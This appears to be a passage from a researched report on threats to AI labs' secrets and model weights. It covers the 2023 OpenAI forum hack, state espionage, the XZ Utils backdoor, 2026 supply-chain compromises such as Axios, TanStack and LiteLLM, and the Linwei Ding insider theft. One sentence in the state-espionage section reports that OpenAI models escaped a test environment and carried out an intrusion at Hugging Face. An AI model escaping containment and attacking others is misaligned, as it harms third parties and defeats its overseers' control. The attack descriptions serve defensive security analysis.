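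Executives told the staff about the break-in at a meeting in April 2023. They also told the board of directors, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they took him for a private individual and knew of nothing that linked him to another country's government. The public learned of the break-in about 15 months after the staff did.

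OpenAI may have been right that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a government, but it did not ask any government agency to check. In 2021, it took FireEye, Microsoft and the US government together to build the case against the SVR. Even if the hacker had no government ties at the time, he could have sold the information later, so his lack of ties would not show where it ended up.

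Customer losses were also a poor measure of the breach's seriousness, because design details are algorithmic insights and OpenAI itself stood to lose from their theft. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He called the dismissal politically motivated, while the company denied that his security concerns had led to it.

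The New York Times report does not explain how the hacker got in or how long he stayed, so the case can't be classified by route. It is better evidence of what an intruder can obtain. The hacker, whom OpenAI believed to be acting alone, obtained information about how a frontier lab's technology worked without reaching the models.

Intruders may still be able to reach internal messages at the labs. In October 2026, security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use, through flaws in other companies' products, according to thezvi's AI newsletter (*AI #192*). The testers were looking for weaknesses, but a spy could have wanted the same access.

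### State spying on AI research, 2025–2026

Google's threat researchers found that state spies and extortion gangs increasingly targeted private AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that the targeting extended beyond AI labs to organisations using AI in government, the military and healthcare. This wording implies that labs were among the targets, but the article names none, and a targeted lab was not necessarily breached.

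In the best-documented state operation of this period, a Chinese-linked group that Google calls UNC6508 spied on American and Canadian universities, medical centres and military research bodies between September 2023 and November 2025. Its interests included AI, defence intelligence, drones and medicine. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* reports that the group got in through flaws in a program for running surveys and databases, then stole logins. The group set the victims' systems to forward it any email containing one of nearly 150 search terms.

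Like the SVR at FireEye, the group used keywords to find what it wanted. But it no longer had to return to search for new messages, because it received them automatically. A researcher who described an unpublished method in an email could have exposed it to the group without anyone opening a file on the institution's network.

In 2026, extortionists stole AI research and AI models from a healthcare organisation, according to @IT's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026), which summarises Google's findings. If the stolen models included their weights, this was a theft of weights, though not from a frontier lab. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that OpenAI's own models carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment, so that intrusion was not the work of a state either.

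Other spies have approached people around the labs. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports the security company's finding that a China-aligned group posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal AI policy experts' logins. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* appears to describe the same campaign, which it says began by April 2025. The targets worked at think tanks, universities and law firms. They were unlikely to hold any model's weights, but a foreign government could learn a good deal from their email about AI development and the people involved in it.

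The labs have begun to recruit people who know how intelligence services work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies preparing for state espionage. The hiring suggests that the labs expect foreign governments to try to get in, but outsiders can't tell from it whether one already has.

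## XZ Utils: two years spent becoming a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a free program that compresses files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. In 2024 a contributor who called himself Jia Tan put a back door into it. Lasse Collin, the volunteer who ran the project, had given him the right to publish releases after he had done more than a year of useful work, so unlike the SVR at SolarWinds, he didn't have to break in.

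This was an insider attack on a supplier and, for anyone who installed the software, a supply-chain compromise. Feross Aboukhadijeh, founder of the security firm Socket, pointed out in comments quoted by the security company Duo that the attacker was the person with legitimate authority to publish the software. Jia Tan needed little more than an email address, whereas a spy seeking a job at a company usually has to pass an interview and some identity check.

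### How a compression tool came to matter for logins

Linux distributions such as Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu are complete systems assembled from thousands of separately managed programs. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). An open-source project's maintainer can approve changes and publish releases, so XZ's maintainer had some influence over a very large number of machines. Collin had held that position since 2009. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), a study of the project's records, describes a community of about ten people in its chat channel.

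Administrators usually log in to remote Linux servers through OpenSSH. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to report to systemd, which starts and stops a machine's services, and the systemd code they added also loaded XZ. Code planted in XZ could therefore run inside the program that decides who may log in. The back door would have let an attacker with a secret key run commands on such a machine without logging in.

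### From first patch to release rights

Jia Tan sent the project his first patch, a small and harmless one, on 29 October 2021 (Cox, 2024, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*). He then sent more patches that look innocent even in retrospect.

In April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was too slow to accept patches. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained a related version of the program. Collin apologised and said Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. In June Kumar accused Collin of losing interest. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand part of the work to someone else. By the end of the month Collin described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

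Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably invented, partly because many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the suspicious accounts and Jia Tan. The pressure on Collin may also have mattered less than it seems. He first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, when the campaign had barely begun, and said Jia Tan had already been helping him in private. Collin was a tired volunteer with one competent helper, and he might have promoted Jia Tan anyway.

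By 30 December 2022, 14 months after his first patch, Jia Tan could change the code without asking Collin. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to March 2023, but Przymus and Durieux date it to December 2022. Jia Tan also took over jobs that gave him control of warnings and publicity. In March 2023 he had a Google service that tests open-source programs send him its reports on XZ, and in January 2024 he moved the project's website to a service he controlled.

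On 20 March 2024 Collin proposed listing Jia Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of the compression code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The position at XZ was about to give Jia Tan some standing in a far more important project. Cox sees no sign that Collin knew what Jia Tan was doing.

### Five weeks in circulation

Jia Tan published the first poisoned version, 5.6.0, on 24 February 2024 and the second, 5.6.1, on 9 March. Collin, who posts as Larhzu (2024), confirms on the project's website that Jia Tan built and signed both. The signatures were genuine, so checking them would have shown only that an authorised maintainer had made the releases.

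Jia Tan still had to persuade the distributions to adopt the new versions. From 27 February he emailed a Fedora developer about including the new version, and on 28 March he asked Ubuntu to take it. Someone using the name "Hans Jansen" made the same request to Debian, and messages from other addresses with no online history supported it.

He may have been running out of time. On 29 February another developer had proposed that systemd stop loading XZ, as part of a general effort to rely on fewer outside programs. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox believes it would have defeated the attack, which had taken more than two years to prepare.

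Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was using a development version of Debian when he noticed that logins were taking too much processing power and that a tool for finding memory faults was reporting errors. He first suspected Debian's copy of XZ, then found that the fault came from the XZ project itself. He privately warned Debian and other distributions on 28 March, and Debian went back to an older version the same day. His public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), recorded that a refused login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoored version and 0.299 seconds without it.

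By then, the first poisoned release had been available for 33 days. Few distributions had adopted either version, and Freund wrote that those that had were mostly using them in pre-release systems. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the back door. Collin checked almost three years of changes and published clean releases on 29 May. He had kept sole control of the project's original website and code storage, so he could move XZ back to systems that Jia Tan had never had access to.

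### One to three years of work

Alejandro Colomar, a programmer, listed 690 changes under Jia Tan's name from the project's public history in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), a post to an Openwall security mailing list. That is between five and six changes a week over the 126 weeks from first patch to discovery. The changes would have taken 1,380 hours, or about 35 full-time weeks, at an average of two hours each, and about 69 weeks at half a working day each.

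Both averages are guesses, and the count leaves out writing emails, reviewing other people's code, running any false accounts and designing much of the back door. One to three person-years seems a reasonable estimate of the total. One person working part-time could have done the low end, and a small team could easily have done the high end. Even the high end is far less than the effort implied by Microsoft's doubtful figure of a thousand engineers for the whole SolarWinds campaign.

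Much of the work required little skill. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than program code, and suspect that he used automatic translation because there were so many languages. Such changes show that a contributor is active and helpful, and people rarely examine them closely. Only eight changes turned out to be malicious, and the genuine work helped him gain the project's trust.

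Jia Tan spent 14 months earning the right to change the code and published the back door almost 14 months after that. The second period was about as long as the SVR spent inside SolarWinds' network before planting its own back door. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to reduce the labour such an attack takes. That would not necessarily make a maintainer trust a stranger any sooner, but it would let one team build up dozens of identities in parallel and accept the loss of several. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody earns a reputation from automated work.

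As far as anyone knows, the attacker gained nothing from this. Nobody saw him use the back door, so what he planned to run is unknown (Schneier on Security, *XZ Utils Backdoor*). But the potential gain was enormous. According to *XZ Utilsバックドア* (2024), an analysis by the internet security company Akamai, the back door came close to dwarfing the one in Orion.

To steal secrets from a particular AI lab, an attacker would have had to wait for the lab to install the compromised version, then find a machine that accepted his connection. The back door worked only if he connected to it, so he couldn't have reached a server that accepted no logins from the internet until he had access to another part of the lab's network. Blocking outgoing connections, which was effective against the Orion back door, would not have stopped him.

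### Luck or open code

Przymus and Durieux call the discovery lucky. Akamai asked how long the back door would have lasted without one curious engineer, and whether the same thing had happened before. A single discovery can't settle that, because it doesn't show what share of such operations come to light. There would be about nine hidden operations for each known one if one in ten came to light, but hardly any if nine in ten did. The lack of other known cases is weak evidence that such operations are rare, because people have barely looked. As late as August 2025, *Beneath the Mask* (2025), a study of malicious contributors, reported no known attempt to search other projects automatically for behaviour like Jia Tan's.

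Open code helped Freund discover the back door. He had no position in the XZ project, but he could trace a half-second delay to it and publish the evidence. Three days after his warning, Cox had reconstructed more than two years of patches and emails from public records. Orion's customers had no such records, and FireEye had to reverse-engineer the finished product to find its back door.

But openness helped people investigate the back door more than it helped them find it. Many people could have read the XZ code, but nobody is known to have found the back door that way. Freund started from a delay and some errors. A user of a closed program could also have noticed these, and a more careful attacker might have avoided them. Because the project was open, a stranger could also work his way up to publishing its releases, which SolarWinds would not have allowed.

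The habit of testing new versions before they reach stable systems probably helped more. The first people to run 5.6.0 included developers able and inclined to investigate odd faults. On 4 March users of Red Hat's distributions had begun to see errors of the kind Freund later reported, and Jia Tan responded with a false explanation and a new version. Someone else might have found the back door if Freund had not, though perhaps only after it had reached stable releases. If a false maintainer's code ran quickly and without errors, testers would have no odd faults to investigate, so the worry about undiscovered cases seems justified.

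### Who was behind the name

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Of the 690 changes Colomar listed, 676 carried the time zone that China uses, and 14 carried zones that cover eastern Europe and parts of the Middle East. Anyone can change the time zone on their computer, so the 14 exceptions could be slips by someone pretending to be in Asia. They could also be changes made while travelling. Another contributor to the Openwall list noticed that Jia Tan mostly took Sundays off, but thought Jia Tan could still be a group working across several time zones. The list's moderator reluctantly let Colomar's analysis through, warning that it risked provoking speculation and hatred.

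Fortune (2024) described the operation as probably state-sponsored. Akamai considered such patience typical of state-backed attackers but could not say which state. Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, compared the attack on the build process only with SolarWinds, but a similar method is not evidence that the SVR, the Russian agency blamed for SolarWinds, was responsible.

The best argument that a state was behind the attack is that somebody worked on it for over two years without any visible income from it. The cost alone doesn't identify the attacker, because a criminal gang or a company could also pay for a few years of one programmer's time.

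### Other attempts to take over projects

In April 2024, about two weeks after Freund's warning, the heads of two open-source foundations reported a similar attempt in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024). The OpenJS Foundation, which looks after widely used web software, had received a series of similar emails from senders using different names. They urged it to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in a popular project and wanted to become maintainers, though they had done little for the project before. The foundation gave none of them access. It also noticed a similar pattern at two projects it did not host, and alerted their leaders and CISA.

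These senders asked to be made maintainers without first doing the kind of work that had earned Jia Tan that role. They may not all have been attackers, since the alert identifies nobody and mentions no malicious code from them. If they were, their failure is little evidence of how more patient attackers would fare. Przymus and Durieux found such attackers hard to tell apart from enthusiastic volunteers.

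Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend having a second developer review every change, even a maintainer's, and considering whether anyone has met the maintainers in person. They concede that good security practices will not stop a persistent attacker of this kind. Many small projects would also struggle to find a second developer.

Jia Tan also worked on other projects. In 2021 he replaced a function in libarchive, another program for handling compressed files, with one that programmers had long considered less secure. Schneier on Security notes that nobody objected at the time. The foundations' alert treats the change as a test of who would notice, but it could have been a beginner's mistake.

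An attacker can also distribute malicious versions of an open-source program without joining the project. From June 2025, a Chinese-linked group hijacked the updates of Notepad++, a free code editor, through the company that hosted them, according to Reuters' *Popular open-source coding application targeted in Chinese-linked supply-chain attack* (2026). The group could send malicious updates to selected users, whereas Jia Tan had to publish the same release for everyone. But the group had access to the update server for about three months, while Jia Tan kept his position at XZ for more than a year and lost it only after using it to plant the backdoor.

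## Supplier compromises that reached AI developers, 2025–2026

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI twice had to replace the certificates that identify its Mac apps because attackers had tampered with free code its programmers used. North Korean hackers were behind the first attack and a criminal group called TeamPCP the second. Neither group seems to have been targeting OpenAI specifically, as each had tampered with code that a great many organisations download.

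### Two poisoned packages at OpenAI

Axios is a free library that programs use to send web requests. Programmers download it from the npm registry about 100 million times a week. In late March attackers took over the npm account of one of its lead maintainers, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI* reports that Microsoft attributed the attack to a North Korean group known as Sapphire Sleet or UNC1069.

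On 31 March an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. The process signed the company's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the programming assistant Codex, so it had access to a code-signing certificate, the credential that proves a program came from its stated publisher. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably failed to take the certificate, because of when the malicious code ran and the order of the signing steps (*Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, 2026).

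OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. Anyone who held it could have passed off malicious software as ChatGPT, which would have put OpenAI's customers in much the same position as SolarWinds'. The attacker would still have had to get people to download the fake from somewhere else, because the certificate gave no access to OpenAI's download pages.

Macs block newly downloaded apps signed with a withdrawn certificate, so OpenAI gave users until 8 May to update, more than five weeks after the exposure. In the meantime, it stopped new software signed with the old certificate from getting Apple's approval, so a Mac would have blocked a fake app unless the user overrode the protection.

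On 13 May, five days after that deadline, OpenAI announced that it was replacing its certificates again. TeamPCP had poisoned TanStack, a family of free libraries for building websites, and the malicious code had run on two employees' devices. The attackers then got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took "limited credential material" and no other information or code. The repositories also contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac and phone apps, so the company replaced them. Mac users had until 12 June to update.

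OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached its users' data, production systems or intellectual property, altered its software, or used the stolen credentials afterwards. These findings are the company's own account. It hired outside investigators after both attacks but did not name them in either notice. The findings are easier to believe because malicious code designed to collect credentials would probably leave most other files alone, but a claim about Mistral, another AI developer hit in the same campaign, casts doubt on them.

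After the Axios compromise, OpenAI began setting its systems to refuse very recently published packages, but the two devices affected in the second attack did not have the new settings yet. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download.

### Mistral's code for $25,000

TeamPCP's campaign compromised hundreds of packages associated with TanStack, Mistral and other organisations, according to The Hacker News (2026). At TanStack, the attackers obtained a publishing credential from the project's automated release system. No maintainer had lost a password or fallen for a fake login page. The attackers could then publish TanStack packages without first contributing useful work for a year or more, as Jia Tan had done at XZ.

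Mistral confirmed that the TanStack compromise had led to the release of tampered versions of the code libraries its customers use to access its models. This made Mistral a compromised supplier to those customers. It said the attack had affected one developer's device and that nothing suggested a breach of its infrastructure.

TeamPCP claimed to have about 5 GB of Mistral's internal source code. It asked $25,000 for the code, promised to sell to only one buyer, and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week. It also offered to destroy the files if Mistral paid.

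In The Hacker News's summary of its response, Mistral neither confirms nor denies this claim. The two accounts could both be true, because one programmer's laptop can easily hold 5 GB of code. But TeamPCP was trying to make a sale, so it had a reason to exaggerate what it had.

If the code is real, the low price suggests that TeamPCP had no buyer who valued it highly. The $25,000 asking price would pay an experienced software engineer for a few months at most. A legitimate competitor could not use stolen code openly, which rules out many of the buyers who would understand it best. A group that believed it had the weights of a leading model would surely have asked for much more. It would also have had far more data to move, since even one terabyte of weights is 200 times what TeamPCP claimed to have.

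### LiteLLM and the key nobody cancelled

LiteLLM is a free program that passes requests from a company's software to AI models from different providers. It needs the company's credentials for those providers, so machines that run it are attractive to thieves. Attackers put malicious code in it twice in 2026. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that investigators linked the first attack, in March, to TeamPCP, and that Australian police have since charged two alleged members of the group.

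The second attack, in October, began with a mistake in May, when LiteLLM's developers published the master key to one of their internal tools. They noticed quickly, removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be cancelled, but they never cancelled the master key.

An attacker used a leaked LiteLLM master key on 10 October, 136 days after its publication, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The key gave access to a tool holding a credential that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories, which gave the attacker control of them all. The attacker targeted two engineers' credentials the same day, but released nothing to LiteLLM's users for another 11 days.

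LiteLLM normally required each release to be approved from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week the developers had relaxed the rule so that they could publish more often, and any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker met this two-person requirement alone by starting a release with one engineer's stolen credential and approving it with another's.

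The poisoned version appeared on PyPI at 11:39 on 21 October. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it 27 minutes later, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. Wiz, another security company, counted about 49,000 downloads in those 104 minutes. Automated systems can download the same package many times for one company, so the number of organisations affected was probably much smaller. As of 26 October, none had publicly confirmed a breach.

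The attack continued after PyPI blocked the package. Nearly three hours after the block, and about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Martin describes this as typical of LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on other people's accounts and leave the owners to pay.

杨 reports that some companies have received bills of more than $100,000 for a single day of such use. One day on one victim's account can cost more than four times what TeamPCP wanted for Mistral's code. The thieves probably earn less than their victims lose, because buyers expect a discount on stolen access. But a credential is tiny, and a thief can use or sell it the same day. To sell a model's weights, a thief would need a buyer who has expensive hardware and is willing to run a stolen model.

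### Hosting companies and what they hold

AI developers also depend on companies that run their models or store their data. Fireworks, the hosting company through which an attacker reached Cursor, blamed its October breaches on criminals looking for access tokens to resell. Uber and Notion were among the customers that lost data.

Fireworks initially said it had found no evidence that the intruders in the first breach had reached customers' models or datasets, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Within a month, it found that they had reached datasets and incomplete models belonging to a few customers. OpenAI published its findings about Axios only ten days after the exposure. A company's first notice deserves less confidence than one it issues after months of investigation, though Fireworks' reversal doesn't show that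 OpenAI was wrong.

The attacker who went through Fireworks to reach Cursor also copied coding sessions that Cursor could use to train models. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* explains that Cursor could use them because the users had not turned on its privacy mode. The sessions came from less than 0.05% of Cursor's users. Cursor noticed the unusual activity, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew to be exposed, but the attacker already had another credential that let him distribute the altered copy of Claude Code. Mistakes in his code apparently stopped the back door from working on many of the machines that installed it.

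Anthropic said its own systems and employees' laptops were not compromised, according to Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH*. The attacker came closer to SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, by breaking into its sister company Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August 2026. The published accounts mention no intrusion at SpaceXAI, but a lab may soon share staff and systems with a start-up that its parent company buys.

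Other suppliers were also breached in the same weeks. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes hackers collecting AI access tokens and using AI tools to speed up their attacks. Wiz called the series of attacks on AI developers' platforms "Black October".

Compromises at some hosts took much longer to discover than the poisoned packages. OpenRouter forwards customers' requests to many companies that run AI models. In November 2026 it dropped three of those companies after researchers found that attackers had been stealing users' prompts for months. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) also reports that OpenRouter removed 125 connections from a list reserved for services that promise not to keep customers' data.

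The difference in speed makes sense because anyone can download a poisoned package and take it apart, and security companies routinely do. A customer of a hosting company sees only the answers that come back, which look the same whether or not someone is copying the prompts. An AI developer's prompts could contain unpublished code or describe a new training method, so a spy could learn algorithmic insights from them without entering the developer's network.

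### November's attacks on Microsoft and 1Password

Attackers reached customers through four more suppliers between 16 and 25 November, according to Novaknown's *Four Suppliers Shipped Attacks to Customers; Only Optimizely Says How* (2026). One of the compromised products was a tool for AI developers, but the published accounts name no frontier lab among the victims.

That product was Microsoft's Agent Framework, a free toolkit for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, reports that the first malicious version appeared at 20:35 on 17 November and the second at 21:08. PyPI had blocked the first before the attacker uploaded the second, and both were gone by about 21:30. Three security companies detected the malicious versions, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into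 Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026).

The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or about 220 in 55 minutes at the average rate. Read found that the attacker received at most 50 batches of stolen data, though some could have contained working credentials. The malicious code looked for credentials for OpenAI and Hugging Face as well as Microsoft's cloud. The attacker seems to have stolen far less than in the LiteLLM compromise, even though this was an official package from one of the world's largest software companies.

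Novaknown reports that Wiz thinks the attacker had a certificate and private key for the internal service Microsoft uses to sign its releases. Microsoft has said only that someone uploaded the two versions without authorisation. If Wiz is right, the attacker used Microsoft's signing credentials to publish malware in Microsoft's name, which is close to what OpenAI had feared in April and May.

The 1Password case could have been far worse, because the company's program stores passwords for people and businesses, and an AI lab that used it would be trusting it with access to many other systems. In November an attacker got into an employee's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. According to 1Password (2026), the attacker copied private source code and planted malicious code in the company's systems that downloaded customers' names, email addresses and other account details.

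According to 1Password, he could not read the stored passwords because only customers have the keys to decrypt them. Few of the other suppliers here could offer that assurance. A hosting company must be able to read a customer's prompts to answer them, and code running on a programmer's computer can usually read what the programmer can. Where a lab has a choice, a vendor that can't read the lab's data is a much smaller risk than one that can read it but promises to protect it.

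Even 1Password's design would give little protection against a tampered version of its app, which could read passwords once the customer unlocked them. The company says its apps were unaffected. But it published its findings six days after starting to investigate, and Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026) notes that the company had not explained how the attacker took over the employee's account or when it cut off the attacker's access.

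The other two attacks had little visible connection with AI. In one, malicious code in a product from Optimizely, which helps companies test their websites, ran on the sites of 178 organisations and earned the attackers about $7,100 in cryptocurrency. In the other, attackers altered at least 7,609 code repositories on GitHub. The security company Apiiro warned GitHub about the repository attack on 15 October, about a month before the first of the other three attacks.

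### What fast thieves reveal about patient spies

Most of these attackers wanted money quickly. A state seeking a lab's weights or methods could wait, as the SVR did at SolarWinds, so the 2026 attacks are a better guide to some parts of a state operation than to others.

These compromises are good evidence about how attackers can get in. Poisoned packages ran on machines at OpenAI and Mistral, although the attackers had apparently chosen neither company in particular. A capable state could presumably do at least as well if it studied which packages a lab uses and which of their maintainers are careless. The process that signed OpenAI's Mac apps was an especially valuable place to run malicious code. The attackers probably missed the signing certificate because of timing. If they had known where their code was running, they might have waited for the certificate to become available.

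An attacker who gets in still has much to do before it can steal the weights. In its notices, OpenAI mentions a signing process, two employees' devices and some code repositories, none of which was necessarily connected to where it stores its models. A state would need to find such a connection, most likely with credentials it collected along the way. The SVR moved from Orion to employees' logins at FireEye in this way, but nobody has shown publicly that it would work against a frontier lab's weights.

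What these criminals stole is a poor guide to what a state would take. They collected credentials because credentials are easy to sell, and the fastest thieves were testing them the same afternoon. No lab in these cases has confirmed losing model weights, perhaps because the thieves couldn't reach any or never looked for them. The partial models at Fireworks suggest that thieves will reach weights stored near something they want.

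The speed of discovery is also misleading. The poisoned LiteLLM package was available for less than two hours, but by then the attacker had been inside the supplier for 11 days, and the key he used had been usable for months. His presence became obvious only when he sent the same malicious code to everyone. The code also collected every credential it could find, whereas the SVR ignored most of the organisations that had installed its back door. A spy targeting one AI lab could write code that did nothing anywhere else, leaving researchers much less to notice.

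The public record also leaves out any poisoned packages that nobody has found, so discovery probably takes longer on average than the news suggests. Researchers found the months of prompt theft at OpenRouter's suppliers because they went looking for it.

Because of these differences, waiting before installing new packages works well against thieves whom others catch within a day, but hardly at all against spies who go unnoticed. If OpenAI had refused every package less than a day old, it would have avoided the October version of LiteLLM and both malicious versions of Agent Framework. A one-day wait would not have stopped the first poisoned version of XZ, which was available for more than a month before Freund's warning, and the Orion back door went undetected for longer than any company could tolerate waiting. Waiting also delays security fixes.

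Limiting what a package can reach is more useful against both. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that companies should delete each build machine after one job, let its credentials expire within an hour and block connections to unapproved addresses. A spy who has planned for these limits may still get past them, but must do so on every machine he uses. At OpenAI, the package did more damage than it could have done alone because the two employees had access to repositories containing certificates.

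A state's patience would help it most in exploiting incomplete repairs. LiteLLM, Cursor and OpenAI had each recognised the problem and fixed most of it, but LiteLLM failed to revoke one key, Cursor missed one credential and OpenAI had not yet updated two devices. The October attacker found LiteLLM's key after four and a half months, perhaps by luck. An intelligence service that continuously watched a lab's suppliers would have a good chance of spotting the next such mistake within days, and would not need to make money from it.

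The attackers also don't divide neatly into fast criminals and patient states. North Korean hackers, who often steal to fund their government, carried out the Axios attack. TeamPCP stole quickly, but the security company Hunt.io found that the group had some of its servers running by November 2025, about six months before the TanStack compromise. The Hacker News quotes Hunt.io's head of research as saying that the group left the servers idle so that they would look respectable.

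A state could also buy what criminals steal. TeamPCP was willing to sell Mistral's code to any buyer, and offered a $1,000 prize in a contest for compromising other open-source packages. A thief with credentials from thousands of machines may not realise that a few of the credentials belong to a frontier lab, or may see them only as a source of free computing. An intelligence service would value them more, but it would have to act quickly. OpenAI replaced every credential in the affected repositories once it found the intrusion, so any bought after that would have been useless.

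## Insiders at AI and technology companies

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account. Google had given him access to the files for his job, so he didn't need a stolen password or a compromised software package. He took chip designs and software documents, not model weights. The case went to trial, so we know more about it than about most insider thefts.

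### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He copied files, the most sensitive of which were restricted to employees whose work related to them, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). This rule kept out most of Google's staff, but it could not stop Ding from stealing the files because his work qualified him for access.

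He uploaded files from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. A thousand files over that period is about 20 a week, which is hard to distinguish from an engineer's ordinary work. Prosecutors also alleged that he copied the files in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection. Accounts of the total vary. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files.

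The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Google hoped some of the chip designs would give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A rival with these documents could build better computers for training models, but would still have to train the models itself.

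The documents were also tiny compared with a frontier model's weights. Even if every page took up a megabyte, 2,000 pages would come to 2 GB, and a terabyte of weights is 500 times as much. Ding's success is therefore weak evidence that an employee could copy weights unnoticed.

### Nineteen months to discovery

Google logged what employees did on its network, including file transfers, and monitored some of the data leaving it. But it did not discover Ding's year of copying until about 29 December 2023, 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after he stopped.

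Google had a warning earlier that month. On 2 December, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days, and an investigator questioned him. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies of Google's confidential information, but didn't mention the 1,000 files in his other account. According to the Justice Department's account of the trial evidence, he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he gave notice on 26 December, so he must have done this after signing the statement.

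In late December Google learned that Ding had promoted his own Chinese start-up, as its chief executive, at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It then suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his past activity. Footage from the office entrance showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. Google had an alarm for employees who seemed to be in two places at once, but according to the indictment it discovered the badge scans from the footage.

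Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before.

Google's logs were good enough to reconstruct a year of copying once someone looked. If the company had checked Ding's whole history after the upload of 2 December, it could have found the earlier copying three weeks sooner, before he downloaded the files to his own computer. That would still have been more than 18 months after the copying began.

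### Two start-ups and an espionage charge

On 13 June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800, or roughly $178,000 a year), plus a bonus and shares. This was a salary for a job, and the indictment's account of the offer mentions no request for Google's files, so it isn't comparable to a bribe for secrets.

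Ding spent almost five months in China from late October 2022 and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to develop software for managing AI supercomputers. A document he circulated there cited experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

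In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, after three hours of deliberation according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that his lawyer had argued that the files weren't trade secrets and that he never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them.

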